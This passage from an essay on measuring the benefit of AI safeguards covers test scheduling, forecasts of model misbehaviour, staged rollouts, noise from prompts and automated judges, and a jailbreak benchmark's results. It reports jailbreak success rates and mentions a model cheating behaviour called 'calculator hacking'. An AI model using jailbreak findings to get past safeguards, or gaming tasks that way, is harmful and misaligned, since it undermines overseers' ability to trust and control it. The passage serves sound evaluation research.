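Every result should list the test date and the model's exact version and settings. FAR.AI, for example, names the two weeks in which it ran its tests and plans to update its leaderboard as new models come out. The evaluator should also set the date of the next test in advance, so that nobody can delay it because they expect bad news. A jailbreak detector may need retesting within weeks, because an unmaintained one goes out of date quickly. Since attackers respond to adoption, it also makes sense to repeat the test when the technique reaches certain market shares, even if the next scheduled test isn't due.

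The best way to test whether early evaluations predict later results is to record a forecast and check it against those results. OpenAI did this with the method that replays past conversations through a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour in several GPT-5 models. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their predictions before looking at the results from real use, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

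For kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. For those that involved disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was correct 92 percent of the time. Tests using prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were correct only 54 percent of the time on the same disallowed-content categories, little better than guessing. A representative sample of ordinary conversations therefore predicted ordinary use much better than a collection of difficult ones.

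For GPT-5.4, the forecasts of exact rates did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 instead of 1.7. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. Without those, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so better engineering could make the method much more accurate.

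The forecasts covered models that OpenAI released within months of one another, so they don't test predictions about a technique that spreads to new companies.

### Staged release and the vanishing comparison group

A developer can also evaluate a safeguard during its release by giving it to a random 10 percent of customers, then to half, and finally to everyone. Until the final stage, the customers who are still waiting show what would have happened without the safeguard, so the developer is less likely to credit it with changes that would have happened anyway. However, some customers get the protection later, which is easier to justify if the developer could not have served everyone at once.

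The comparison becomes less precise as more customers adopt the safeguard. The table shows the margin of error for a developer with 1,000 customers whose results have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Customers with the safeguard | Customers without it | 95 percent margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | ±2.5 |
| 900 | 100 | ±4.1 |
| 990 | 10 | ±12.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | no comparison possible |

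The last ten customers may also be unusual. If they refused the safeguard or could not make it work, they differ from the other 990 in ways that affect the result. Attackers that the safeguard blocks elsewhere may target them too. A developer should therefore plan the comparison while plenty of customers are still waiting for the safeguard, and might keep a small random group without it for longer.

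Even a good comparison between customers doesn't show how the benefit depends on the adoption share, because that share is the same for both groups. To measure this, an evaluator could randomly give some regions low coverage and others high coverage, but online attackers can easily move between regions.

For the most serious harms, such as help with a biological weapon, a developer should not turn off the safeguard for a random half of its customers. It can instead hire testers to attack the system in private, with the safeguard on and off. This still measures the safeguard's benefit against current attacks after everyone has adopted it, but it can't show what real attackers are doing.

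### Noise from prompts, settings and judges

Measurement noise can make even a well-planned test give the wrong answer. Beyer and colleagues point out that most safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some studies use as few as 40. If an attack works on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7 to 58.3 percent.

A safeguard's benefit is a difference between two rates, so estimates of it are even less certain than estimates of a single rate. With 150 separate prompts in each condition, the margin of error can be about 11 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 2,100 prompts per condition, although using the same prompts in both conditions usually reduces the number needed.

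Small technical choices can also change an evaluation's result. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 in several reasonable ways, changing details such as the conversation format and the precision of the calculations. The attack success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent, and fell to 47 percent when they left out the system prompt. A later evaluator who made different choices could find a change of 14 percentage points with the same model and attack.

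Automated judges add their own errors. In one comparison that Beyer and colleagues re-examined, an automated judge rated OpenAI's o1 as safe on about 88 percent of harmful prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 79 percent, a statistically significant difference. Human reviewers put them at 92 and 90 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy often fell close to chance when the attack, the model or the topic changed. Inaccurate judges inflate the success rate most for attacks that make many attempts, because each attempt is another chance for the judge to wrongly flag an answer as harmful. The paper proposes multiplying the success rate by the share of flagged answers that people agree are harmful. If a judge gives an attack a 60 percent success rate and is right about half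 the answers it flags, the corrected rate is 30 percent.

That correction ignores harmful answers that the judge missed. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both kinds of error from a small set of human-labelled answers and allows for them when testing whether a failure rate is below a limit. The formula from the first section, in which t is the share of harmful answers the judge catches and f the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, can also be reversed:

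true rate = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

Labelling a few hundred answers takes few resources compared with running the attacks. But the labelled answers must resemble those in the test, and a standard benchmark published in October 2026 shows what can happen if they don't.

### What the MLCommons benchmark fixes and leaves open

MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI, built a benchmark to make jailbreak results easier to compare. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then disguised by 11 jailbreak methods. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent, a difference they call the Resilience Gap.

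The benchmark avoids several common faults. It compares the same requests with and without an attack, and scores both by a standard MLCommons had developed for a separate safety test. It selects models mainly by number of downloads, so researchers can't simply choose convenient ones. It also reports its judge's error rates, which few evaluations do.

But it includes no closed models and uses only single messages that don't adapt to the model being tested. It has only 24 requests in each of 11 categories of harm, and the plain rate for violent crime, 1.56 percent, is three unsafe answers out of 192. The researchers also kept only requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely in a preliminary test, so the requests are not a random sample.

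The average also hides large differences between models. The gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Those three may have recognised the attacks, failed to understand them, or given disguised answers that the judge misread. An earlier version of the benchmark had found an average gap of 19.8 points. The models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions, so the drop to 7.57 does not show that models became much safer.

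The judge's published error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's results. On a set of human-labelled answers, the judge missed 16.4 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. If it had wrongly flagged safe answers at that rate throughout the benchmark, even a perfectly safe model would have scored 37.9 percent unsafe, twice the average measured under attack. Its false alarm rate on the benchmark must therefore have been far lower, and nobody outside the project can tell how large the correction should be.

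The Resilience Gap also measures the effect of attacks on a model, not the benefit of a safeguard. To measure that benefit, an evaluator would have to run the attacked half of the benchmark twice, with and without the safeguard.

### Secrecy, expense and delay

Strong tests can help attackers by showing them which methods work. Maple and colleagues therefore withhold the exact prompts, code and names of the attacks, and publish results for weapons only as an average over all the models. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the full evidence under controlled conditions. Secrecy makes the results harder for outsiders to check, but it stops developers from training on the test. This seems a good compromise as long as someone independent actually inspects the evidence. FAR.AI follows a similar policy and gave the companies it tested an unredacted report before publication.

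Repeated testing also takes a lot of computation. Beyer and colleagues note that one popular attack can require 256,000 runs of the model for a single prompt, so many university researchers cannot run large tests. But the size of the test should depend on the claim. If an inventor reports an attack success rate of 2 percent and an adaptive attack breaks 45 of 50 prompts, those 50 prompts are enough to reject the claim. Showing that a defence almost never fails takes many more. An evaluator can run a small test every month and repeat the full one only when the small test, the model or the threat changes.

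The most serious objection to demanding proof of a benefit at scale is that it could delay useful safeguards. If a safeguard would prevent 100 harmful incidents a month, withholding it during a six-month trial allows 600 incidents that it would have prevented. More testing is worth this delay only if the result could change the decision about whether to adopt the safeguard. Gechter and colleagues likewise found that experiments are most valuable where it is uncertain whether a programme is worthwhile.

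In the classifier example, the plausible benefit ran from 26 to 37 points. If a benefit of 10 points would justify the classifier's cost and false alarms, the developer should install it now and measure the exact benefit later. If it would take 30 points, a staged release would be better, because the true benefit could be above or below 30. An early result was likewise enough to justify requiring the third brake light, because its benefits exceeded its cost even after most of its measured effect had disappeared.

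Acting early makes most sense when a safeguard is cheap, easy to remove and added to existing protections. The case for it is much weaker if a developer plans to use the early result to justify releasing a more dangerous model or removing another safeguard. If the classifier's benefit turns out to be 26 points instead of 60, adding it to existing protections still improves safety, but a developer that removed a safeguard worth 40 points to make room for it is less safe than before.
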